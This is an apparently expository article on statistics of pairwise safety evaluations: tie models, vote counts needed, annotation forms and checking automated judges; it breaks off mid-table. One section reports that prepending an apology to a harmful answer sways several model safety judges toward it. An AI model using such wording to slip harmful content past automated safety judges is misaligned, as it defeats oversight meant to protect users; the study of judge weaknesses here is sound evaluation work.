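Researchers who work with Arena votes often count a tie as half a win for each model. Arena's public log records "tie" and "both bad" separately, but an analysis can easily merge them. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a study of how well leaderboards withstand forged votes, counts both as half a win, which makes 35.7% of about 1.8 million votes ties. Chen and colleagues, who used the same log, report that 18.7% of votes were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both bad", so nearly half of the merged ties were rejections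 of both answers.

An evaluator could instead give each model half a point for "both good" and nothing for "both bad". A would then score 35 and B 25, and both scores would fall if "both bad" votes became more common. But a model that won 35 comparisons and lost 65 would also score 35, so readers would still need the "both bad" rate.

### Adding a term for ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967 and Davidson another in 1970, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied both to Arena votes. Let γA and γB be the strengths of the two models. Rao and Kupper's version is

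P(A wins) = γA / (γA + θγB)

P(B wins) = γB / (θγA + γB)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

where θ is at least 1. The logarithm of θ acts as an indifference margin on the scale of log strengths. Davidson's version is

P(A wins) = γA / S

P(B wins) = γB / S

P(tie) = ν√(γAγB) / S

where S = γA + γB + ν√(γAγB), so that the three probabilities add up to 1.

Davidson's model fits the example with a strength ratio of 20/10 = 2 and a tie parameter of ν = 70/√(20 × 10), or about 4.95. Two equally strong models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν) (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). Here that is 71%, slightly more than the 70% in the data. The parameter describes how common ties are with these annotators, prompts and instructions, not how good the tied answers are.

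Rao and Kupper's model fits the same counts exactly with a strength ratio of 1.5 and θ = 6. Davidson's ratio of 2 is the odds that A wins when ties are excluded, while Rao and Kupper's 1.5 is the odds that A would win if annotators had no tie button and followed whatever small difference they perceived. A would win 60% of those forced choices.

Results from one pair of models can't show whether Davidson's version or Rao and Kupper's is right, because each version has two adjustable numbers and fits those results perfectly. The two versions make different predictions for other pairs. If A were ten times as strong as B, Davidson's with ν = 4.95 would still predict 59% ties, and Rao and Kupper's with θ = 6 would predict 36%.

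A single tie parameter may not be enough when there are many models. When Ameli and colleagues used one to fit about 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Giving each model its own tie tendencies cut those errors about a hundredfold. The choice of method hardly changed the ranks of the top models, though lower ranks changed more.

The tie rule generally affects the order of models less than the distances between them. Firth and colleagues explain that when every model meets every other equally often, Davidson's model produces the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. On Arena, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between their main ratings and ratings that dropped all ties. But half-votes compress the distances, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in their simulation. In the example, half-votes make A's Bradley–Terry strength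 only 1.22 times B's.

How ties are scored matters most when a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one. Bakshi and colleagues measured how lopsided such votes are and got 1.37 after dropping ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each version gave 1.19. Davidson's model gave 1.43 if only ordinary ties counted as ties, and 1.21 if "both bad" votes did too. Merging the two labels therefore lowered the estimate about as much as switching from dropped ties to half-votes.

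### Why the fitted strengths can't give an unsafe rate

Even with a term for ties, only the ratio of strengths matters. The CRAN software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* therefore describes the fitted abilities as relative, not absolute. These models can't give an unsafe rate, because that requires a fixed threshold and they don't have one.

Adding a fixed reference to the comparison, such as a set of answers that only just pass, would supply a zero point. But a strength would still be an average over all prompts, so a model that is slightly better than the reference on most prompts and catastrophic on a few could have the same strength as one that always just passes.

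The raw "both bad" count gives some information about absolute safety. If annotators named a winner only when that answer was acceptable, A's unsafe rate in the example is between 40% and 50%, depending on how many of its ten losing answers were unsafe, and B's is between 40% and 60%. If some winners were the less harmful of two unsafe answers, either rate could be as high as 70%. Narrowing these ranges would require a separate verdict on each answer.

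### Do draws mean that two models are equally good?

Half-votes treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong. Live rating systems do the same. In Elo, the system used in chess, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and K sets the size of the step. If A is the favourite with an expected score of 0.64 and K is 10, a draw costs A 1.4 points and gives them to B.

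Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether these adjustments help. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They tested four rating systems this way, once with all the updates and once without the updates for draws. Draws still counted when they scored the predictions.

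| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated vote by vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

The gains are small. On the search votes, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so using fewer votes doesn't by itself explain the gains. TrueSkill gained least, perhaps because its formula already allows for draws.

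Tang and colleagues then looked at when draws happen, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and two models that answer a factual question correctly will give the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

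### A study that finds the opposite

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that closely matched models tie more often. For each pair of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee calculated the margin, which is how far the stronger model's share of those votes was above 50%. Margin and tie rate had a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 percentage points or less.

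Tang and colleagues asked whether a particular vote would be a draw, which depends heavily on the prompt. Lee averaged over hundreds of prompts per pair of models, which removed most of the variation between prompts and made differences between pairs easier to see. This difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also grouped their battles by rating gap, and a doubling of the tie rate among closely rated models should have shown up there.

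A more important difference is probably how evenly matched the models were. In Lee's main Arena analysis, the stronger model in the median pair won 82% of decisive votes. In the text votes that Tang and colleagues used, the rating systems picked the winner of decisive battles only about 61% of the time, which suggests that most opponents were close. Davidson's model predicts little variation in ties among such opponents. If equal models tie 36% of the time, models that split decisive votes 61–39 should tie 35% of the time, and models that split them 82–18 should tie 30% of the time. The nearly flat pattern that Tang and colleagues found therefore roughly matches the predictions of a standard tie model and is not evidence against it.

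The treatment of "both bad" votes may also contribute. Tang and colleagues had a single category for draws, and their 30% to 40% is close to the combined 35.7% for Arena's two labels. Lee's median of 11.4% is much lower, so it probably covers only ordinary ties. In a separate analysis of votes on computer code, Lee discards both "tie" and "both bad" votes. If "both bad" votes added 17 percentage points for both close and distant pairs, Lee's 21% and 11% would become 38% and 28%, a much smaller relative difference.

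Merging ties with "both bad" votes could also hide an effect of hard prompts, which may produce fewer ordinary ties but more double failures. Tang and colleagues found no significant change in draws at the difficult end of their scale, but they would have seen the same result if these two effects had cancelled out.

Bakshi and colleagues found that different versions of one model tied in 44% of votes and unrelated models in 35%. Most of this gap remained among pairs with similarly close scores. Pairs whose answers used more similar wording also tied more often. Related models tend to be close in strength and to write alike, so part of Lee's correlation may come from similar answers. Lee's main analysis also included only 34 pairs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8.

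The studies can therefore both be right. A high tie rate is weak evidence that two models are equally safe, because an evaluator can raise it by choosing easier prompts. Ignoring draws may improve a ranking, but some draws in a safety evaluation are cases where both responses failed. Those cases matter most, so the evaluator should still count them separately.

### How many judgements are enough?

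Lee gives a simple formula for the number of decisive votes needed to detect a lead:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the margin. With this many votes, a real lead of that size will be statistically significant at the 5% level nine times out of ten. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes. The last column below applies the formula to an evaluation like the example, where only 30% of comparisons produce a winner.

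| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | Comparisons needed if 30% are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 26 | about 90 |
| 66.7% | 95 | about 320 |
| 60% | 263 | about 880 |
| 55% | 1,051 | about 3,500 |
| 52% | about 6,600 | about 22,000 |

With 30 decisive votes, the example could reliably detect only a lead of about 80 to 20. Many contests are much closer. Margins were 0.1 or less in 17.6% of Lee's Arena pairs and in 41% of the pairs that wrote code. The typical close Arena pair needed about 500 decisive votes. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result often means too few votes, not equal models. A finding of "no significant difference in safety" after 100 comparisons is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

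Lee also tested three ways of handling ties, using a pair with a smaller margin than 90% of the others:

| Treatment of ties | Margin | Judgements needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote to each model | 0.105 | 300 |
| Count them against the first model | 0.093 | 385 |

These numbers don't quite follow from the formula, which gives about 149, 239 and 304, but the proportional increases are nearly the same. More seriously, the calculation exaggerates how many extra comparisons half-votes require. If a share t of votes are ties, half-votes multiply the margin by 1 − t and the variance by roughly 1 − t, but the formula includes only the change in the margin. For the example, it gives about 1,050 comparisons with half-votes, when about 320 are enough. Ties do increase the number of comparisons needed, because they don't produce a winner, but splitting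 them requires almost no more comparisons than dropping them.

Lee recommends estimating the margin in advance with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the 95% confidence interval for that 56% runs from 42% to 69%, so the number needed could be 75 or many thousands. It seems safer to first decide the smallest difference that would matter and plan for that.

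The formula also requires votes to be independent. If three annotators judge every prompt and their votes correlate at 0.5, 300 votes contain as much information as 150 independent ones. Adding prompts would then help more than adding annotators per prompt.

The votes should also come from direct comparisons of the two models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between related models estimated the win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used.

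### Training on ties

Developers who train models on preference labels face the same choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has to drop ties or pick a winner arbitrarily. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adds ties to DPO with a formula equivalent to Rao and Kupper's. For a pair with a winner, the method requires the model to favour that answer by a margin. For a tied pair, it pushes any preference the model has back towards zero.

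They trained two small models on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties, and their method predicted preferences better than DPO. It also outperformed DPO on ordinary data without ties, so part of the benefit comes from the margin. The ties were pairs whose two responses GPT-4 had given equal quality scores, not pairs that people had judged equal.

For safety training, a "both bad" pair shouldn't be treated as an ordinary tie. The method would learn to favour neither dangerous answer over the other, but the label wouldn't make either less likely. Guo and colleagues' formula has the same limitation as the scoring models, because it depends only on the difference between the answers. Dropping the pair avoids training on a misleading label but loses the information that both answers failed. Methods that learn from approval or disapproval of single answers, such as Kahneman–Tversky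 optimisation, could use both answers as negative examples.

In later work, Bakshi and colleagues suggest that for pairs with a winner, DPO may misjudge the gap between two answers from the same model, because people judge similar answers more decisively. In an older set of human votes on summaries, votes on same-model pairs were 1.17 times as lopsided as expected, but the training part of the data, taken alone, didn't show the effect. They treat the idea as unresolved.

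### What to publish beside a win rate

A safety report should publish the count for every button, since readers can calculate any of the scores above from the counts but can't recover the counts from a score. For the invented evaluation, the full set of figures would be:

| Figure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Votes for each option | A 20, B 10, both good 30, both bad 40 |
| Win rate, with the tie rule and confidence interval | A won 66.7% of the 30 decisive votes (49% to 81%) |
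| "Both bad" rate, with confidence interval | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| Unsafe rate of each model | Not measured; needs a verdict on each answer |
| Smallest lead the evaluation could reliably detect | About 80 to 20 |

The report should also name the opponent, give the dates of the votes, and describe the prompts, since easy prompts produce more ties. If it corrects the "both bad" rate for drift, it should include the raw rate too.

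## How do forced human labels distort the checking of automated judges?

Developers often have a language model compare answers because it is faster and cheaper than paying people. *SHARD* did this for most of its comparisons. To choose a judge model, a team usually has several people label a small set of items, takes the majority label for each, and picks the candidate model that matches those labels most often. If the labeling form gave people too few options, the team may pick the wrong judge, which then makes thousands of comparisons that nobody checks.

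### When more than one label is reasonable

Suppose a user wants to stop taking an antidepressant. Answer A only tells the user to see a doctor, while answer B explains how to reduce the dose slowly. A is safer if the user will see a doctor, and B is safer if the user will stop anyway. An annotator who can't tell which is true may find both "A" and "B" reasonable labels, but a forced choice records only one.

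Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the full set of labels that an annotator finds reasonable the *response set*. Their model of how response sets turn into votes is

votes = F × E × θ

- **θ** (theta) is the share of annotators who would have each response set after a careful reading.
- **E**, the error matrix, gives the probability that a lapse of attention turns one response set into another.
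- **F**, the selection matrix, gives the probability that an annotator with a given response set presses each button.

A form with only A and B has three possible response sets: A alone, B alone, or both. If nobody makes an error, the formula reduces to

P(press A) = θA + f × θAB

P(press B) = θB + (1 − f) × θAB

where f is the probability that an annotator who finds both reasonable presses A.

Suppose 70% of annotators press A and 30% press B. Perhaps 70% find only A reasonable and 30% find only B reasonable. The votes would also split this way if 40% found only A reasonable and 60% found both reasonable and flipped a coin. In the first case, 30% of annotators would reject A as the safer answer, but in the second, none would. Errors can also shift the votes. If a tenth of the torn annotators in the second case overlook the reasons to choose B, the votes become 73% and 27%.

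### Two judges with the same score

Forced labels can hide a bad judge. In an invented example, annotators compare 100 pairs and agree on which answers in each pair could reasonably be called safer. On 20 pairs, they agree that either answer could be, but they all choose A, perhaps because it is more polite.

| Pairs | Reasonable choices | Forced label | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | A | A | A |
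| 20 | A | A | A | B |
| 20 | A or B | A | B | A |
| 20 | B | B | B | B |

Each judge matches the forced label on 80 pairs and picks A 60 times. In every disagreement, the judge picks B and people picked A. Kappa and any other measure of agreement with these labels would therefore be the same for both judges. But judge 1 always makes a reasonable choice, while judge 2 makes an indefensible one on 20 pairs. The team can see this difference only if annotators may mark every reasonable answer.

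### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as spotting toxic comments and checking summaries for factual errors. The judges worked in two formats, choosing either one label or every label that could reasonably apply.

Comparing the formats shows how each judge chooses when it would accept either label. Guerdan and colleagues measure this with β (beta), the share of a rater's negative labels, such as "not toxic", for which the rater would also have accepted the positive label. In a preprint of the study, they found that β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges rating the fluency of summaries.

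A difference in β can change a decision. Suppose 30% of people label an answer unsafe and β is 0.3. Another 21% (0.3 × 70%) labeled it safe but would also have accepted "unsafe", so 51% find "unsafe" reasonable. A team that blocks answers when at least half of annotators find "unsafe" reasonable should block this one, but would let it through if it counted only the forced votes. The cut-off is a policy choice, and a cautious team could set it much lower.

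*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared judges on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating how common a property is. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The earliest version of the paper reported 34%, based on five models and the toxicity task alone. In an example on lguerdan's code page for the paper, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the forced-choice method.

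The 31% is a worst case based on simulated human response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of β values for the human raters, based on those of the judges. For the toxicity task, they also selected comments with low agreement among the original raters. On some tasks, the usual check still found the best judge. None of the tasks asked which of two answers was safer, so the 31% is not an estimate of the expected loss in a pairwise safety evaluation.

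The alternative that worked best compares response sets directly. For each label, it takes the share of people who find the label reasonable and the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it, then squares the difference. A team that already has many forced votes doesn't have to collect all its ratings again. In the simulations, about 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate how people choose when they find more than one label reasonable, and the resulting choice of judge was almost as good as with complete information.

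For teams that have only forced votes, the researchers recommend comparing the full split of human votes with the judge's split, instead of comparing majority labels. Their advice on how to measure the difference varies, as they favour one direction of KL divergence in the preprint's main text, the opposite direction in an appendix caption, and Jensen–Shannon divergence on the code page.

### When does a tie option complete the form?

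Guerdan and colleagues call a form *fully specified* when every possible response set has its own option. They prove that, even if annotators make no errors, the distribution of response sets can be recovered from votes only when the form is fully specified. An A-or-B form needs a third option to meet this condition, and the instructions must tell annotators to choose it whenever they find both A and B reasonable. When annotators judge a single answer as "safe" or "unsafe", a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose.

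An ordinary tie button won't necessarily do this. "About equally safe" doesn't describe the antidepressant pair, in which each answer is clearly safer for a different user. An annotator who sees a tiny difference may also find both "A" and "tie" reasonable. Three options allow seven response sets (a five-point scale allows 31), so adding an undefined tie button can leave the form further from fully specified than it was with two options. This may partly explain why workers in the search experiment hardly agreed on which pages were "equivalent".

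Even a fully specified A-or-B form doesn't record whether both answers are dangerous, which still takes a separate verdict on each.

### Annotators who handle doubt differently

The model assumes that all annotators have the same error rates and, when torn, the same probability of choosing a given label. This matters little for a fixed group, because E and F can be the group's averages. It matters more when a team measures how one group chooses and applies the result to another group.

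Suppose that among both staff and crowdworkers, 20% find only "unsafe" reasonable, 20% find only "safe" reasonable, and 60% find both reasonable. When forced to pick one label, staff who find both reasonable choose "unsafe" 90% of the time, and crowdworkers who find both reasonable choose it 30% of the time. Among staff who choose "safe", 23% would also accept "unsafe". If the team assumes the same rate for crowdworkers who choose "safe", it will estimate that 52% of all crowdworkers find "unsafe" reasonable, when the true figure is 80%.

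Differences between items cause a similar problem. The experiments used the same β for every item in a task, although annotators are presumably undecided more often on items about antidepressants than on items about bomb recipes.

Errors can also favour a particular judge. The proof in the preprint shows that they can reverse a ranking if they push the human labels towards one judge's answers. lguerdan's code page nevertheless says that even hasty response sets rank judges reliably, because human error affects only the human side of the comparison. The simulations didn't properly test for such reversals, because they generated the judges' answers independently of the human errors. In practice, people and models may both mistake a polite tone for safety.

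### What an apology does to a model judge

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether irrelevant wording sways models that judge safety. They collected human labels on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse. Two outside specialists judged each of these, and three trained annotators judged each of the others.

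The 11 model judges agreed with the human labels 62% to 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the annotators' and the judges' instructions. When two answers were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to pick the one of higher quality, and could choose a tie if the answers were very similar. The judges were told to call a tie whenever two answers were equally safe. If a fifth of the pairs were equally safe but differed in quality, a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would agree with the annotators at most 80% of the time. A judge that ignored its instructions and chose the higher-quality answer in those pairs could score higher. The annotators had also studied a detailed safety rubric, while the judges got only a short prompt with two examples.

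The researchers then made small changes to the answers. They tested the effect of apologies by adding a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged, so a harmful answer kept all its harmful content. They tested the effect of length by having a model reword an answer at greater length without changing its meaning.

In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of that answer, and the correct verdict was a tie. The second test altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against another model changed. The table shows six of the judges. In the columns for altered copies, +100 would mean the judge always preferred the altered answer, and −100 that it always preferred the original.

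| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology: altered copy | Apology: change in win rate, points | Extra length: altered copy | Extra length: change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |
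| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the copy with the apology. In the more realistic second test, the apology raised the altered model's win rate by 15 points, which could easily decide a comparison between two similar models. Extra length had little effect in that test, and several judges preferred the shorter version when they compared an answer with its longer copy. The common belief that model judges favour long answers therefore didn't hold for safety.

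Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement with people, but apologies hardly affected its judgments. A team that chose its judge by agreement alone would have rejected it for one that apologies affected more. However, changing the order of the answers moved Command R Plus's win rates by 13 points. A majority vote among Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B matched people 70% of the time and was less sensitive to irrelevant changes than single judges generally were, but apologies and answer order still affected it.

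These judges are several generations old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models. The tests also don't show whether the same apologies would mislead people, because only the models judged the altered answers.

### What this means for the human form

If people are swayed by apologies when they have to choose, forced labels can give the most biased judge the highest score. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs opens with an apology. In 60 pairs, one answer is clearly safer, and all the annotators and judges pick it. In the other 40, both answers are equally safe, and annotators who must name a winner choose the apologetic one 30 times.

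| What the judge does on the 40 equal pairs | Agreement with forced labels | Agreement when people can mark a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the apologetic answer | 90% | 60% |
| Flips a coin | 80% | 60% |
| Calls a tie | 60% | 100% |

The most biased judge ranks first when judges are checked against the forced labels, and the only accurate one ranks last. The last column assumes that people use the tie button correctly. They often don't, but without the button they can't mark an equal pair correctly.

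Human raters and automated judges should also have the same options and the same rule for using them. If the judge must call a tie when two answers are equally safe, raters shouldn't break that tie by quality. A team can ask about quality in a second question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. Teams that do this need human verdicts on the same questions, because a vote for A or B can't confirm the judge's answers to them.

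For pairs like the antidepressant one, annotators could tick every label they find reasonable from "A is safer", "B is safer" and "about equal". Ticking both A and B would mean the answer depends on something the prompt leaves open, while ticking only "about equal" would mean the annotator sees no real difference. This may add little work, since according to the code page, marking every reasonable option could even be easier than choosing one when there are only two or three, though this needs more research. If it is too much work for the whole dataset, collecting these labels for a small sample like the one in the simulations may be enough.

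## How can a team test its options and criteria before relying on them?

A form can record a judgement the annotator already holds or lead them to make one up, and the labels look the same either way. To tell the two apart, a team has to ask the same people for the same judgement more than once and see what changes.

### Four things a label can be

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four kinds of response:

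- No opinion: the annotator has no view and answers because the form demands it.
- An opinion built on the spot: the annotator goes by whatever stands out at that moment, and something else may stand out next week.
- An artefact of the form: the annotator misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer.
- A real preference: the annotator's view stays much the same over time and under different wordings.

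There is no sharp boundary between the kinds. An annotator who has to choose between two identical bomb recipes probably has no opinion. If one answer is more dangerous and the other is ruder, the annotator may form an opinion based on whichever feature they notice first.

| Check | What a changed or wrong label suggests | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair after some days | No opinion, a close call or a lapse of attention | Mistakes the annotator makes both times |
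| Reword an item without changing its meaning | An opinion that depends on wording | How much of the change is ordinary noise |
| Swap the order of the answers | A habit of favouring one side, or hasty reading | Biases that travel with an answer, such as a liking for apologies |
| Insert pairs with known verdicts | Inattention or a misread rule | How annotators handle close calls |
| Ask for reasons | A criterion the team didn't intend | Whether the reason really decided the choice |

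An annotator who always takes "safer" to mean "more polite" could pass the repeat, rewording and order checks. To detect this misreading, a team has to read the annotator's reasons, interview the annotator or compare their labels with a known verdict.

### Repeating pairs

Giving annotators the same item twice suits safety work because it doesn't require them to agree with one another. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that two people may reasonably disagree about hate speech, but each should still judge the same item consistently.

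Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their scores for the replies. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

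The researchers classed 25 of these cases as no opinion, 14 as opinions built on the spot, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these shares don't show how common each kind is among all labels. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a person had a preference by asking whether anyone could plausibly have one about the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as no opinion, though some of those people may have been reacting to the rest of the conversation. The paper also gives two very different rates of conflicting scores for near-identical PRISM items, 20% of 683 pairs in the main text and 55% of about 44,000 in an appendix.

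*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal details, included a cleaner repeat test. Ten participants came back after three days and compared the same stored answers again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
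| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of unchanged votes is about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because only ten people made the comparisons. The 15-point gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance (p is about 0.17). The form also allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 changed votes may have moved to a tie instead of to the other answer. People were asked which answer they would rather receive, not which was safer. The result is still a warning, because about a third of the choices had changed three days later, even though the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences.

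A team can check whether annotators answer consistently by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. The combined repeats are enough to assess the form, but one person's repeats are too few to justify dismissing that person, because someone who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

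### Rewording items and swapping answers

To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

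The averages help explain these gaps. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording moved many people in the same direction. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, as random noise would, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The app prompts may not be equivalent either, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which prompts counted as equivalent.

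Nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how much people's ratings would have varied without any rewording. A team should repeat some items unchanged and reword others, then compare how often answers change in each group.

Swapping the order of the answers is easier, because the content stays identical. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of models in ten Indian languages, showed 10% of pairs a second time with the answers reversed, and over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators leaned towards the second answer by about 5%. They could have been favouring whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

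### Known verdicts and reasons

The simplest pair with a known verdict is two identical answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to check eight people who rated how similar two answers were. It also repeated some pairs later in reverse order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This standard is lenient, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time.

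A team can't use identical answers to check a forced choice, because neither option is a correct label for them. A team also needs pairs in which both answers clearly fail, to see whether annotators use the button meant for such pairs. In the study by Watts and colleagues, annotators could mark two answers as equally good or bad, but they still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where both answers contained made-up information. Some of those votes may be right, because one answer can be less wrong than the other.

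Easy pairs won't catch everything. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

Annotators' written reasons for their choices are less reliable than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between answers from Anthropic's data. On four of each person's 20 pairs, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the person's choice on the next page and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. In 182 of 200 cases (91%), they didn't object. Many praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

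The page showed one answer with no "A" or "B" label, so some people may have forgotten which they chose. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. Reasons are more useful for finding misread criteria. If annotators keep writing "more polite" under a question about safety, the team can see that they are misreading the criterion and clarify it.

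### Are inconsistent annotators wrong, or only uncertain?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. They warn that treating all annotators alike makes harm labels too dependent on unstable judgements.

"Inconsistent" here means that a person's ratings vary widely within one theme, such as harm to children, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts from benign to clearly harmful, so careful annotators should vary their ratings. Suppose one prompt asks how schools teach children about online safety and another asks how to win a child's trust in secret. By this measure, a person who rates them 5 and 95 looks less consistent than a stricter person who rates both 95. This could explain part of the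 finding that "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

The two headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that. To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority. 17 labels flipped when they drew only from the consistent half instead of from everyone, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum, 28 out of 150. Filtering out inconsistent annotators accounts for only the 17 flips, or 11.3%, and drawing from a random half would also flip some labels, since most of the prompts were borderline by design.

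Annotators who really change their votes aren't necessarily wrong either. Suppose an annotator finds A safer 80% of the time and B safer 20% of the time. Two of their votes on the same pair would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the October test. An annotator who is certain about 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest would also match 68% of the time. A third vote wouldn't distinguish the two annotators, because all three votes would match 52% of the time in both cases.

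A forced choice suits the first annotator, but the form needs a tie or "both bad" button for the pairs the second annotator decides at random.

A team can also ask annotators to review their own votes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators review their labels for whether one sentence follows from another, along with their explanations. It counted a label as an error only if the annotators who gave it rejected every explanation they had given for it. A safety team could show an annotator their two conflicting votes on a pair, with the reasons for each. If they reject one vote, it was probably a mistake, but if they stand by both, the pair is a close call for them. Given Wu's result, the screen shouldn't say whose votes these are, because people may defend whatever they are told they chose.

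### Why repeats aren't enough

A form can produce very stable labels that would still change if the team used a different, equally sensible form. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes this point about language models that label data, and recommends varying the design while keeping the items the same.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a form for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw every option on one screen labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% for those who checked a whole batch for hate speech and then went through it again for offensive language. The tweets had no agreed correct labels, so the experiment couldn't show which version was better. A pilot that has to choose between forms also needs expert verdicts.

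### A pilot with 360 annotators

The pilot below is an untested illustration. The team randomly assigns each person to one of three forms: a forced choice, the four labels (A, B, both good, both bad), or the two-step form with a verdict on each answer. Half the people using each form get a one-sentence definition of "safer", and the other half get detailed criteria. All six groups judge the same 120 pairs.

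| Pairs | Expert verdict | Forced choice | Four labels | Two-step form |
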